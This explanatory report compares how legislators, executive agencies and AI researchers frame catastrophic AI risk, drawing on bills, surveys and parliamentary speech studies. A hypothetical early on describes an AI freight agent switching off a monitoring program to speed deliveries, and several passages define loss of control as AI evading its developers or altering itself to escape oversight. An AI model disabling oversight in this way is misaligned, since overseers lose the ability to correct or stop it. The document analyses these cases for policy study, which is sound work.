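# How legislators and AI researchers frame catastrophic AI risk

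## What does it mean to frame a risk, and which AI risks are called catastrophic?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems such as electricity, food supply and hospitals. Some AI researchers and AI laboratory employees warn of such harm, and some warn of human extinction or a permanent loss of control over machines. Legislators have also taken up catastrophic risk, so the usual account that they and government agencies talk mostly about vehicles, weapons, jobs and national competitiveness is at least incomplete. On 29 September 2025, California enacted Senate Bill 53, a law on catastrophic risk from AI. The same day, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that includes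 its own definition of superintelligence.

Two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still want the government to do opposite things. Social scientists study this as framing. Comparing how legislators and AI researchers frame risk therefore takes more than counting the words they use.

### Diagnosis and remedy

Entman's *Framing* (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is in the wrong and what to do. His example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, and US support for the other side as the remedy.

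Framing works by omission as much as by emphasis. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. They worded the choice in two ways, neither of them false. When the wording was about lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When it was about deaths, only 22% chose the same programme, now described as one under which 400 people would certainly die.

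The sociologists Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, separate "diagnostic" framing (what is wrong, and who or what is to blame) from "prognostic" framing (what to do about it). Some of the research they review suggests that a diagnosis narrows the range of remedies that seem reasonable. But it does not determine which remedy people choose. The American movement against the death penalty, for example, split into people who wanted to abolish it and litigators who tried to save their clients one at a time.

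In speeches about AI, too, the diagnosis does not always predict the response. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, selected those on AI and work, and coded diagnosis and response separately. Social democrats described AI as a threat about as often as they described it as an opportunity, but the responses they proposed leaned towards promoting its adoption, so counting only their warnings would have given the wrong impression of their policy.

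### One system, four descriptions

In a hypothetical case, a company sells an AI agent (software that plans and carries out tasks by itself) to run a freight network. The agent books lorries, buys fuel and rewrites parts of its own code. One night it switches off a monitoring program that was slowing deliveries, and forty lorries of refrigerated medicine end up at the wrong port.

In a product safety frame, this is a defective product. The harm is the spoilt medicine, the cause is the manufacturer's poor testing, and the disabled monitor is one fault among others. Test standards, incident reports, recalls and liability in court are the established remedies.

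Someone who sees an employment problem may worry about the several thousand dispatchers and clerks whose work the agent does, and hardly care about that night. An agent that never made a mistake might be worse for those workers. Chueri and Törnberg sort the possible responses into compensation (unemployment insurance, a basic income), training, investment in adoption, and regulation or restriction, which runs from worker safeguards to moratoria and robot taxes. People who agree that the problem is employment can still support opposite policies, since investment speeds the technology up and a moratorium stops it.

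Now suppose an army uses the same agent to move its ammunition, and a rival state is building a better one. The problem is now that the country may fall behind, or that an enemy may hijack the system. Faster procurement, export controls on computer chips and tighter security are natural responses. Faster procurement would also put the agent into more places.

A person worried about loss of control focuses on the monitor and considers the lost medicine minor by comparison. A machine with a harmless goal removed one of people's means of correcting it, and a more capable machine might do so where nobody could undo the damage. This framing can lead to proposals to limit what the agent can reach, test for such behaviour before release, or stop building stronger systems until someone can show that people will be able to stop them.

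These remedies can conflict. A recall deals with this agent but not with next year's, and a military race is incompatible with a halt. But one politician can hold several of the diagnoses at once. In the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, an "adverse AI incident" may be a loss-of-control scenario, a risk of weaponisation by an adversary, a threat to critical infrastructure, or a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. The bill addresses them all by requiring developers of systems above a threshold of computing power to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, or pay at least $1 million a day.

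### Which risks count as catastrophic

The word "catastrophic" has no fixed threshold. Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most powerful models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, so a legislator who votes on "catastrophic risk" in this sense does not necessarily believe that AI could end civilisation.

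Federal law sets a much higher threshold. In December 2022, Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. The definitions are in Title 6 of the US Code, *Domestic Security*, and the examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and "emerging technologies", but not AI by name.

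Scholars have not agreed on definitions either. *Extinction of the human species* notes that global catastrophic risk has no single crisp definition and that only some global catastrophes would lead to extinction. Many writers extend existential risk to any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define that loss as one of potential or of expected value, and which probabilities would go into the calculation. *Democratising Risk* criticises an influential approach under which failing to reach a technologically mature and enormously valuable future would itself be an existential catastrophe. A person can reject that approach and still fear extinction. The wider sense, extinction or an equally permanent loss, is more useful here because some warnings about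 AI describe a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything.

Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of AI. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with expert nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. If a terrorist used such help to make a pathogen, the result could be catastrophic misuse without loss of control, because the AI would have done what its user wanted.

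"Loss of control" is the least consistently defined of these terms. The safety report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes that definition. The Senate bill lists seven conditions, any one of which is enough. The first is that a system behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, so a chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English would seem to qualify. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) similarly counts a chatbot that gets round a guardrail as technically a loss-of-control event, and treats loss of control as a matter of degree. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, propose three degrees: deviation, which is easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which is very harmful and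 hard to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as extinction. They also found that government bodies use the phrase with quite different meanings. The US road-safety agency uses it for a car that swings off its driver's intended path, and in defence documents it can mean that an adversary has taken over a weapon.

Loss of control can also happen without an AI system resisting people. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a distinction between active cases, in which AI systems get around or oppose oversight, and passive ones, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people could lose control through enough disruption, even if no AI gained any.

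Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are levels of ability, not kinds of harm. AGI matches people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence far exceeds them in nearly all of it. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists a dozen competing names for advanced AI, and people draw the boundaries differently. Under the Senate bill, an AI that only matches human performance in most domains can be an "artificial superintelligence" if it can also act autonomously for long stretches and potentially alter itself to escape oversight. Some writers whom Stix and colleagues review tie loss of control to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell says it requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

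The cases below, all hypothetical, show how the categories cross.

| Case | Catastrophic? | Existential? | Misuse? | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gets round a content filter | No | No | Only if a user meant harm | On the broadest definitions |
| Terrorists use AI to make a pathogen that kills a million people | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The same pathogen kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
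| A criminal sets an agent to attack hospital networks, then cannot stop it | If enough hospitals fail | No | Yes | Yes |
| Governments delegate decisions to AI and can never take them back, though nobody dies | If lost prospects count | If lost prospects count | No | Yes, passively |

### Who is speaking

The government side consists of elected legislators, whose staff draft bills and prepare questions for them, and executive agencies, which apply the law, write rules under it and often buy AI themselves. The other side consists of academic AI researchers, the staff of the laboratories that build the most capable systems, and the executives of those companies. News reports can easily group these last three together as "AI experts" or "the industry".

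Executives, laboratory staff and academics have different things to gain and lose. An executive speaks for a company and answers to its investors. An executive's warning may be sincere and still advertise the power of the product, or encourage rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Laboratory staff may see systems before the public does, but they may also own shares in the company and can lose their jobs by contradicting it. Academics are freer to speak, though they often know less about unreleased models, and some take company money.

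In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to a California Assembly committee analysis that quotes the letter. Counting these employees and their chief executive as one group would hide the disagreement that the letter was about. Senate Bill 53 treats companies and employees separately, requiring the largest developers to publish their own safety frameworks and giving employees a protected route for reporting.

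These groups overlap. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the safety report, is a university professor who is also affiliated with LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, and the report's reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI professionals also disagree among themselves. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) drew on 57 interviews with AI professionals and on millions of articles and posts, and found that one of the main disputes was whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

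Three more terms describe how a concern passes from such people to a legislature. Agenda-setting is the process by which a few of the many possible issues get serious attention from decision-makers. Salience is how prominent and important an issue is to a given group at a given time. An expert signal is anything experts do to convey their views to others, such as testifying, answering a survey, signing an open letter or resigning. A signal tends to be more credible when the sender gives up or risks something to send it.

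### Speech, belief and votes

People's public statements, beliefs and votes are three different things to measure, and are easy to confuse.

Speech is the easiest evidence to collect, but it depends on the speaker's position. Chueri and Törnberg found that parties in government were more likely to present AI as an opportunity and parties in opposition more likely to present it as a threat, even after adjusting for party family, country and year. Winning an election is unlikely to change politicians' beliefs about AI enough to explain this difference. Silence is also ambiguous, since a legislator may worry about extinction but not mention it because they think voters would find the subject strange.

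Researchers have to use surveys and interviews to learn what people believe, and their questions partly frame the issue. Entman cites American polling in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The same person may likewise answer a question about "AI safety" differently from one about "human extinction from AI".

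A vote shows whether a politician supports a particular bill, which is only indirect evidence of how they see the risk. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to set up safety programmes before training them. Senate Bill 53 addressed the same concern about catastrophic harm with what a later California Assembly analysis calls a "very light-touch approach", based on transparency. A politician could share the concern behind both bills and support only one of them. The state Senate first passed Senate Bill 53 by 37 votes to 0, then agreed to the Assembly's amendments in September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Because the text changed between the votes, we can't tell from the counts whether any senator's estimate of the danger also changed.

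## Which AI risks do legislators talk about?

American legislators have proposed many laws on self-driving cars, military AI and jobs, the subjects they are usually said to focus on. But by 2019 they were also writing bills about faked videos and biased software, and they have since taken up newer concerns. Members of Congress mostly treated self-driving cars as a benefit that old rules were delaying, while they talked about job losses as a harm.

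Legislators talk about AI more than they used to. AI came up in the congressional record more than three times as often in the 116th Congress (2019–2020) as in the 115th (2017–2018), according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021). *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports 88 AI-related bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neither count is sorted by risk, so both treat a request for more research money the same as a warning.

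### Vehicles and weapons

In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. The bill would have let each manufacturer exempt up to 100,000 vehicles a year from federal safety standards, up from 2,500. It would also have barred states from making their own rules on the design of self-driving cars, and required manufacturers to write cybersecurity and privacy plans. Its supporters talked about the danger of human drivers. They pointed to the more than 37,000 people who had died on American roads in 2016, blamed most crashes on human error, and saw getting self-driving cars onto the road sooner as the remedy.

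The Senate's version, the AV START Act, got through committee that October but never reached a floor vote. Several Democratic senators objected that the cars were unproven. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, wanted Congress to leave out heavy trucks, and both bills did. Concerns about jobs therefore played a part even in bills that seem to be only about vehicles.

Representative Bob Latta, who sponsored the House bill, reused its title for bills in 2021 and 2026. The 2026 version would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for the road. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, which Representative Vince Fong introduced in 2025, would let driverless trucks cross state lines with nobody on board. All these bills deal with the risk of crashes. A faulty fleet could cause many crashes, but a regulator could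 still recall the vehicles.

One worry members of Congress have had about military AI is that a rival will get ahead. In 2018 they used the annual defence bill to set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on how the United States could advance the technology for its own security.

The other worry is that the United States will give its own machines too much control. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, three Democrats and a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have prohibited federal spending on any autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon, or selects targets for one, without meaningful human control. The Pentagon already had a policy of keeping a person in the decision, but the sponsors wanted it in statute so that a later administration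 could not drop it without Congress. Congress did not pass the bill, though its defence act for the 2025 fiscal year included a milder statement that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

The nuclear bill is hard to classify if weapons count as an ordinary political subject and catastrophe as a researchers' subject, because a nuclear war started by a machine would be a catastrophe on any definition. Still, the sponsors were addressing one use of AI, and banning that use would address the danger as they described it. The ban would do less about a system that gained access to weapons without permission.

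### Jobs

Legislators have responded to job losses more with reports and reporting requirements than with restrictions. In 2018 Representative Darren Soto introduced the AI JOBS Act, which would have required the Department of Labor to report on how AI was affecting the workforce. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner went further with the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the department regularly how many people they had laid off because of AI. Both bills address the lack of good figures, so legislators could vote for them whether they expect mass unemployment or think the fear is overblown.

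In October 2025 the minority staff of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions published a report for the committee's ranking member, Senator Bernie Sanders, estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. Sanders repeated some of the estimates by occupation in a *Guardian* article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*: 89% of fast-food workers, 64% of accountants, 47% of truck drivers and 40% of registered nurses. The staff used ChatGPT to help produce these estimates, so they are weak evidence about the labour market, but they show what Sanders thought the harm was. The report's remedies included a 32-hour working week and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines.

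In the *Guardian* article, Sanders asks about surveillance, teenagers who treat chatbots as friends, and the electricity that data centres use, as well as jobs. He asks whether leaders would be more willing to go to war if they had robot soldiers. He also asks whether people could lose control of the planet to a machine smarter than they are, a possibility he had discussed with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Sorting American politicians by their best-known AI concern would put Sanders under jobs and leave out his other concerns.

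### Speeches about AI and work

We can't judge from one politician's article how common any of these concerns is. The broadest evidence on jobs comes from Chueri and Törnberg, whose collection contains 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched the speeches in their original languages for words related to AI, automation and algorithms, which left 19,411 candidates. They then used Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick out the 5,317 that connected the technology to work. Of these, 3,076 did so directly, for instance by discussing wages or skills, and the rest through broader subjects such as productivity.

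The model also labelled each speech's diagnosis (threat, opportunity or both) and its remedies. The researchers did not give it the speaker's party. On 538 speeches that a person had also coded, the model's labels for whether a speech concerned AI and work matched the person's 97.8% of the time. Its labels for diagnosis and remedy were less reliable but still good, with F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.88 (missed and wrong labels both lower the score, and 1 is perfect). Agreement on relevance dropped to 85.8% when a second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty.

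Job displacement and lost income made up about half (53.1%) of the threat content. Workplace control, such as monitoring by software, accounted for 19.5%, the risk of falling behind in the AI economy for 14.8%, and skills gaps for 12.5%. These percentages are best read as approximate because the topics come from an automatic grouping of summaries that Chueri and Törnberg call exploratory.

The remedies leaned heavily towards more AI:

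| Remedy | Share of remedies mentioned | The two largest topics within it |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Growth and national investment (39.1%); adoption, productivity and public-sector capacity (31.3%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and media (36.1%); safeguards against displacement (27.2%) |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling employees (45.6%); AI talent and research (28.9%) |
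| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support (64.0%); shorter working time (36.0%) |

Speakers hardly ever proposed replacing lost incomes. The two compensation topics together had 125 mentions, fewer than one might expect if speakers mostly feared for people's incomes. Even the calls for regulation were more often about copyright than about displaced workers. Chueri and Törnberg suggest this may be because few people had yet lost a job in a way that voters would blame on AI.

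Party families raised AI and work about equally often but said very different things about it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis described AI as a threat, and the main remedy they proposed was regulation. Greens also tended to describe AI as a threat, but they were evenly split between regulation and investment. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right speakers described AI as an opportunity in 80 to 86% of such speeches and as a threat in about a third (a speech could do both). Social democrats were in between. Workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right, yet its speakers talked about national competitiveness, much as the mainstream right did.

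The study included only speech about work, so it cannot show how often legislators raised other risks. The 53.1% is a share of the threats speakers named while discussing AI and work, where job loss is the obvious one to name. About 14,000 of the candidate speeches were not about work, and Chueri and Törnberg did not sort those by subject. Some will have been false hits, and the rest could have been about drones, deepfakes or human extinction.

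Speeches about AI and work are also rare, though their share has grown quickly. In the first four months of 2026, 1.70% of all speeches were candidate AI speeches and 33.8% of those concerned work, or about 0.6% of all speeches. In 2023 the figures were 1.06% and 18.0%, or about 0.2% of all speeches. The collection covers only floor debate in lower houses, so its United States data also leave out the Senate, where Sanders, Hawley and Markey sit, and all committee hearings.

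### What state committees left out

Many American states have set up committees to study AI, and 18 had published reports when Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, compared them with research from human-computer interaction (the study of how people and computers affect each other) and related fields. The research side consisted of 65 documents from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks that researchers at MIT maintain. The team recorded every risk that a committee mentioned, however briefly, and matched it to the repository's categories. Some of the results:

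| Risk | Research documents that mention it | Committee reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals, in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
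| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Worse performance for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

With 18 reports, each report is worth more than five percentage points. The 16% for cyberattacks and weapons means three reports. (The paper's text has 13% at one point, which no whole number of reports out of 18 would give.)

No committee mentioned an AI system pursuing its own goals. Most of the committees' reports came out in 2024 or 2025, well after newspapers had covered such warnings, so the committees almost certainly knew of the idea. They mentioned risks involving jobs, discrimination and misinformation about as often as the researchers did.

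The comparison is uneven, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. They took the research documents from a collection of works that set out to classify AI risks, and such works will name more risks than reports from committees that also have other purposes. Eleven of the committees had economic growth among their purposes, and ten wanted to improve government services. States also have no nuclear weapons or foreign policy, so their committees had less reason to discuss risks in those areas. Governors created some of the committees, so the reports don't reflect only legislators' views. These differences don't fully explain a count of zero, but a committee's failure to mention a risk is weaker evidence of what its members believed than the table suggests.

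The committees also wrote more about benefits than about risks, and in more depth. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed the benefits of AI in each sector, and separately on how fully it discussed the risks. Government services got 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks. Agriculture got no points for risks. The mix of outside participants may help explain this difference. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 came from industry and three from civic groups.

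*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Washington. According to the paper, ten of the sixteen participants in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 represented the technology industry, and senators largely accepted what these ten said about the technology's potential. The paper argues that the hearings put the benefits of AI above its present harms and risks. But *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects statements by American policymakers who took misuse and loss of control seriously, including one who said of the end of humanity, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that". These quotations show that some policymakers held such views in 2024, but not that the views were typical.

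### What state and local officials said in surveys

Researchers can also ask legislators directly, though few answer. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got replies from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Among other things, the researchers asked whether the risks of particular uses of AI outweighed the benefits.

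| Use of AI | Democrats who saw more risk than benefit | Republicans who saw more risk than benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Personalised recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Police use | 51% | 18% |
| Labour automation | 30% | 18% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% |

Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so one person's answer changes a Democratic percentage by more than two points. People who reply to a survey about AI may also be unusually interested in AI. The large gaps between the parties are probably still real, and they fit the parties' older disagreements about the police and the military.

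Vehicles and automation each worried fewer than a third of respondents in either party, though they are two of the three subjects through which legislators are said to see AI. The use that worried Republicans most was the recommendation of posts and videos, which is not among those three. Asked to choose, a year before ChatGPT came out, 73% of respondents said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators needed to take more seriously, and 65% wanted to start regulating immediately.

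Hatz and colleagues surveyed a larger but less powerful group, the elected officials of counties, towns and townships. They asked about the effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, and got 524 complete responses in 2022 and 504 from a different sample in 2023. In the pooled results, 83% of officials expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 64% weaker data security. A majority (56%) thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely, and 24% said they didn't know. Just under half (48%) expected fewer jobs, while 17% expected more. One of the few benefits many officials expected was better local transport and infrastructure (51%).

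OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in officials' expectations about any of these specific effects, but support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share of officials who expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. Officials seem to have become more worried about AI in general without focusing on a new specific concern.

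Neither survey can show how many officials feared extinction or loss of control. The local officials' survey listed seventeen effects, ranging from mental health to great-power war, but included neither of these. The researchers say that the list reflects their own priorities, and an official who feared losing control of AI could have expressed this only in the general question. Many officials also had little practical reason to think about such risks, since 57% thought their local government was unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

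### Deepfakes, chatbots, data centres and cyberattacks

State laws already covered other harms before ChatGPT. Jacobson and colleagues counted five state laws from 2019 to 2022 that regulated AI and did more than set up a study group. An Idaho law required transparency about the software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. An Illinois law required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and a Colorado law dealt with discrimination by insurers. The other two, in Colorado and Alabama, were about facial recognition. The count leaves out state laws on self-driving cars and faked election videos. The five laws are about secrecy, bias and surveillance, not weapons or mass unemployment.

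Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Their harm is easy to picture and has an identifiable victim. They reached Congress early, when Senator Ben Sasse introduced a bill against malicious deepfakes in December 2018. Texas and California passed laws against election deepfakes in 2019. Hatz and colleagues note that three states passed laws on generative AI and deepfakes in political advertising in 2023. In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the House had passed by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

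Legislators took up children's use of chatbots later. In 2024 South Dakota's legislature was already studying AI together with minors' access to the internet. In September 2025 parents told a Senate subcommittee about teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and the next month Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Sanders cites a poll in which 72% of American teenagers said they had used AI for companionship. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill on advanced AI and loss of control a month before the GUARD Act, so concern for children evidently doesn't keep legislators from also worrying about loss of control.

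In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the most drastic remedy, a bill for a federal moratorium on new data centres. Sanders writes that a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, will use as much electricity as 750,000 homes, and he points to local opposition over electricity bills and water. Only 16% of the state committee reports had mentioned environmental harm. A moratorium would also slow the development of AI, so people who fear superintelligence might support it even if they care little about electricity bills.

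Legislators have long worried that hackers will break into AI systems, and the 2017 vehicle bills addressed this through cybersecurity plans. The separate risk that hackers will use AI to carry out attacks gained attention more recently. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to carry out much of a hacking campaign, and the House Homeland Security Committee asked the company's chief executive to testify. Such hacking is misuse as the term is used in discussions of catastrophic risk, although most cyberattacks do far less than catastrophic damage.

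### Which years the claim fits

The claim that legislators see AI in terms of vehicles, weapons and jobs is most accurate for Congress in 2017 and 2018. The SELF DRIVE Act got further than any other AI bill, the defence committees were thinking about China, and Soto was asking for figures on jobs. But the claim was incomplete even then, because the FUTURE of AI Act of December 2017 would have set up a federal advisory committee to consider bias and accountability as well as the workforce.

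That summary no longer holds from 2019. In April of that year, Democrats in both chambers introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made companies check automated decisions for bias, and state legislators were beginning to pass laws on hiring and facial recognition. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest view of the years that followed, using a language model to check 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 for 24 kinds of risk. System security, robustness (whether a system works reliably) and failures of governance came up more often than most social and economic risks. Environmental harm rarely came up, which fits with data centres becoming an issue late.

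That result reflects the attention of the federal government as a whole, because the documents Hung and colleagues studied include executive orders and agency papers as well as bills that did not pass. The rarely mentioned "devaluation of human effort" is a separate risk category from inequality and declining job quality, though it sounds like unemployment. Most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences. National security was among the sectors with the most coverage, so the part of the claim about weapons describes federal attention in this period better than the rest does.

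Since 2023 the three subjects have remained on the agenda alongside deepfakes, chatbots, data centres and cyberattacks. The share of parliamentary speech about AI that concerned work nearly doubled between 2023 and early 2026. By 2025 some members of Congress were holding hearings and writing bills on superintelligence, so they were discussing the same danger as the researchers who warn of losing control of AI. State legislators still seem to have been discussing mostly different dangers from those researchers, and no state committee report mentioned an AI system with goals of its own.

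## How do executive agencies frame AI?

An executive agency's legal mandate determines much of how it frames AI, even before its officials have formed an opinion about the technology. Unlike a legislator, who can propose a law about any danger, an agency can act only under powers that a legislature has already given it. Each power comes with a description of the harm it addresses, such as a defective vehicle or a misled customer, and agency staff must describe a problem with an AI system in those terms before they can act on it.

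### A car with a defect

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) works under a 1966 law that has manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. If a vehicle turns out to have a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, the manufacturer must tell the agency and the owners and fix the defect for free. The agency can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. In 2016 NHTSA told manufacturers that the same law covers the software that drives a car.

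Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, went through this procedure in 2026. In May it paused its freeway rides and issued a recall because its cars had trouble with construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company's June recall filing described more than a dozen cases of cars driving into closed work zones. An AI researcher might see this as a general weakness of machine learning, which often fails in situations unlike those in its training data. Under the 1966 law it is a defect, and the manufacturer has to repair it. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides in late July.

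The updates did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

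The DMV could act within a week because companies need its permission to operate, so it only had to restrict permits that Waymo already held. Draft rules that the California DMV (2025) published in December 2025 bar autonomous vehicles from public roads, except for testing, until the manufacturer has a deployment permit. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working. The restriction stays until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

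The DMV imposed the freeway ban although there had been no collision and nobody had been hurt. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the ban with the company's claim that its cars crash much less often than human drivers, with 82% fewer injury crashes. Most of the miles behind that figure were probably driven on city streets, but if it also holds on freeways, the ban may put some passengers into more dangerous cars. The DMV did not have to settle this question to act, because the hazard was easy to picture, Waymo was clearly responsible for it, and the company had a permit that the DMV could restrict. Officials who worry about a model escaping its developer's control have no equivalent permit to restrict.

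### A weapon that fires at the wrong target

The Defense Department is both a regulator of military AI and its main customer. Its Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", attacks on people or things that the commander did not intend to attack. Designers must build the weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields them.

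The directive treats autonomy as an engineering and command problem, like those armed forces have long had with mines and missiles. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. A model that helps plan a campaign but does not select targets or fire weapons is mostly outside the directive's scope, however capable it is.

The department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic also centred on autonomy. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, traced the dispute to a debate about using AI in the planned Golden Dome missile defence system, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said the military was working out procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. Anthropic wanted extra safeguards on military use of its models. The department rejected its terms as an infringement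 on the military's authority and declared the company a threat to the U.S. supply chain, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). Anthropic sued in two federal courts. A judge in California ruled for the company, and an appeals court in Washington had not ruled by September.

Anthropic presented the restriction as a safeguard, but a department that needs dependable weapons would see a supplier that can refuse some uses of its product as a weak point in the supply chain. Michael said the military needed to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way".

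### A safety incident as a consumer problem

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, opened the main federal investigation into AI safety incidents in 2026. On 30 September, a spokesperson confirmed that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over potential safety risks from their products. In October, it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information about potential consumer protection violations, including documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

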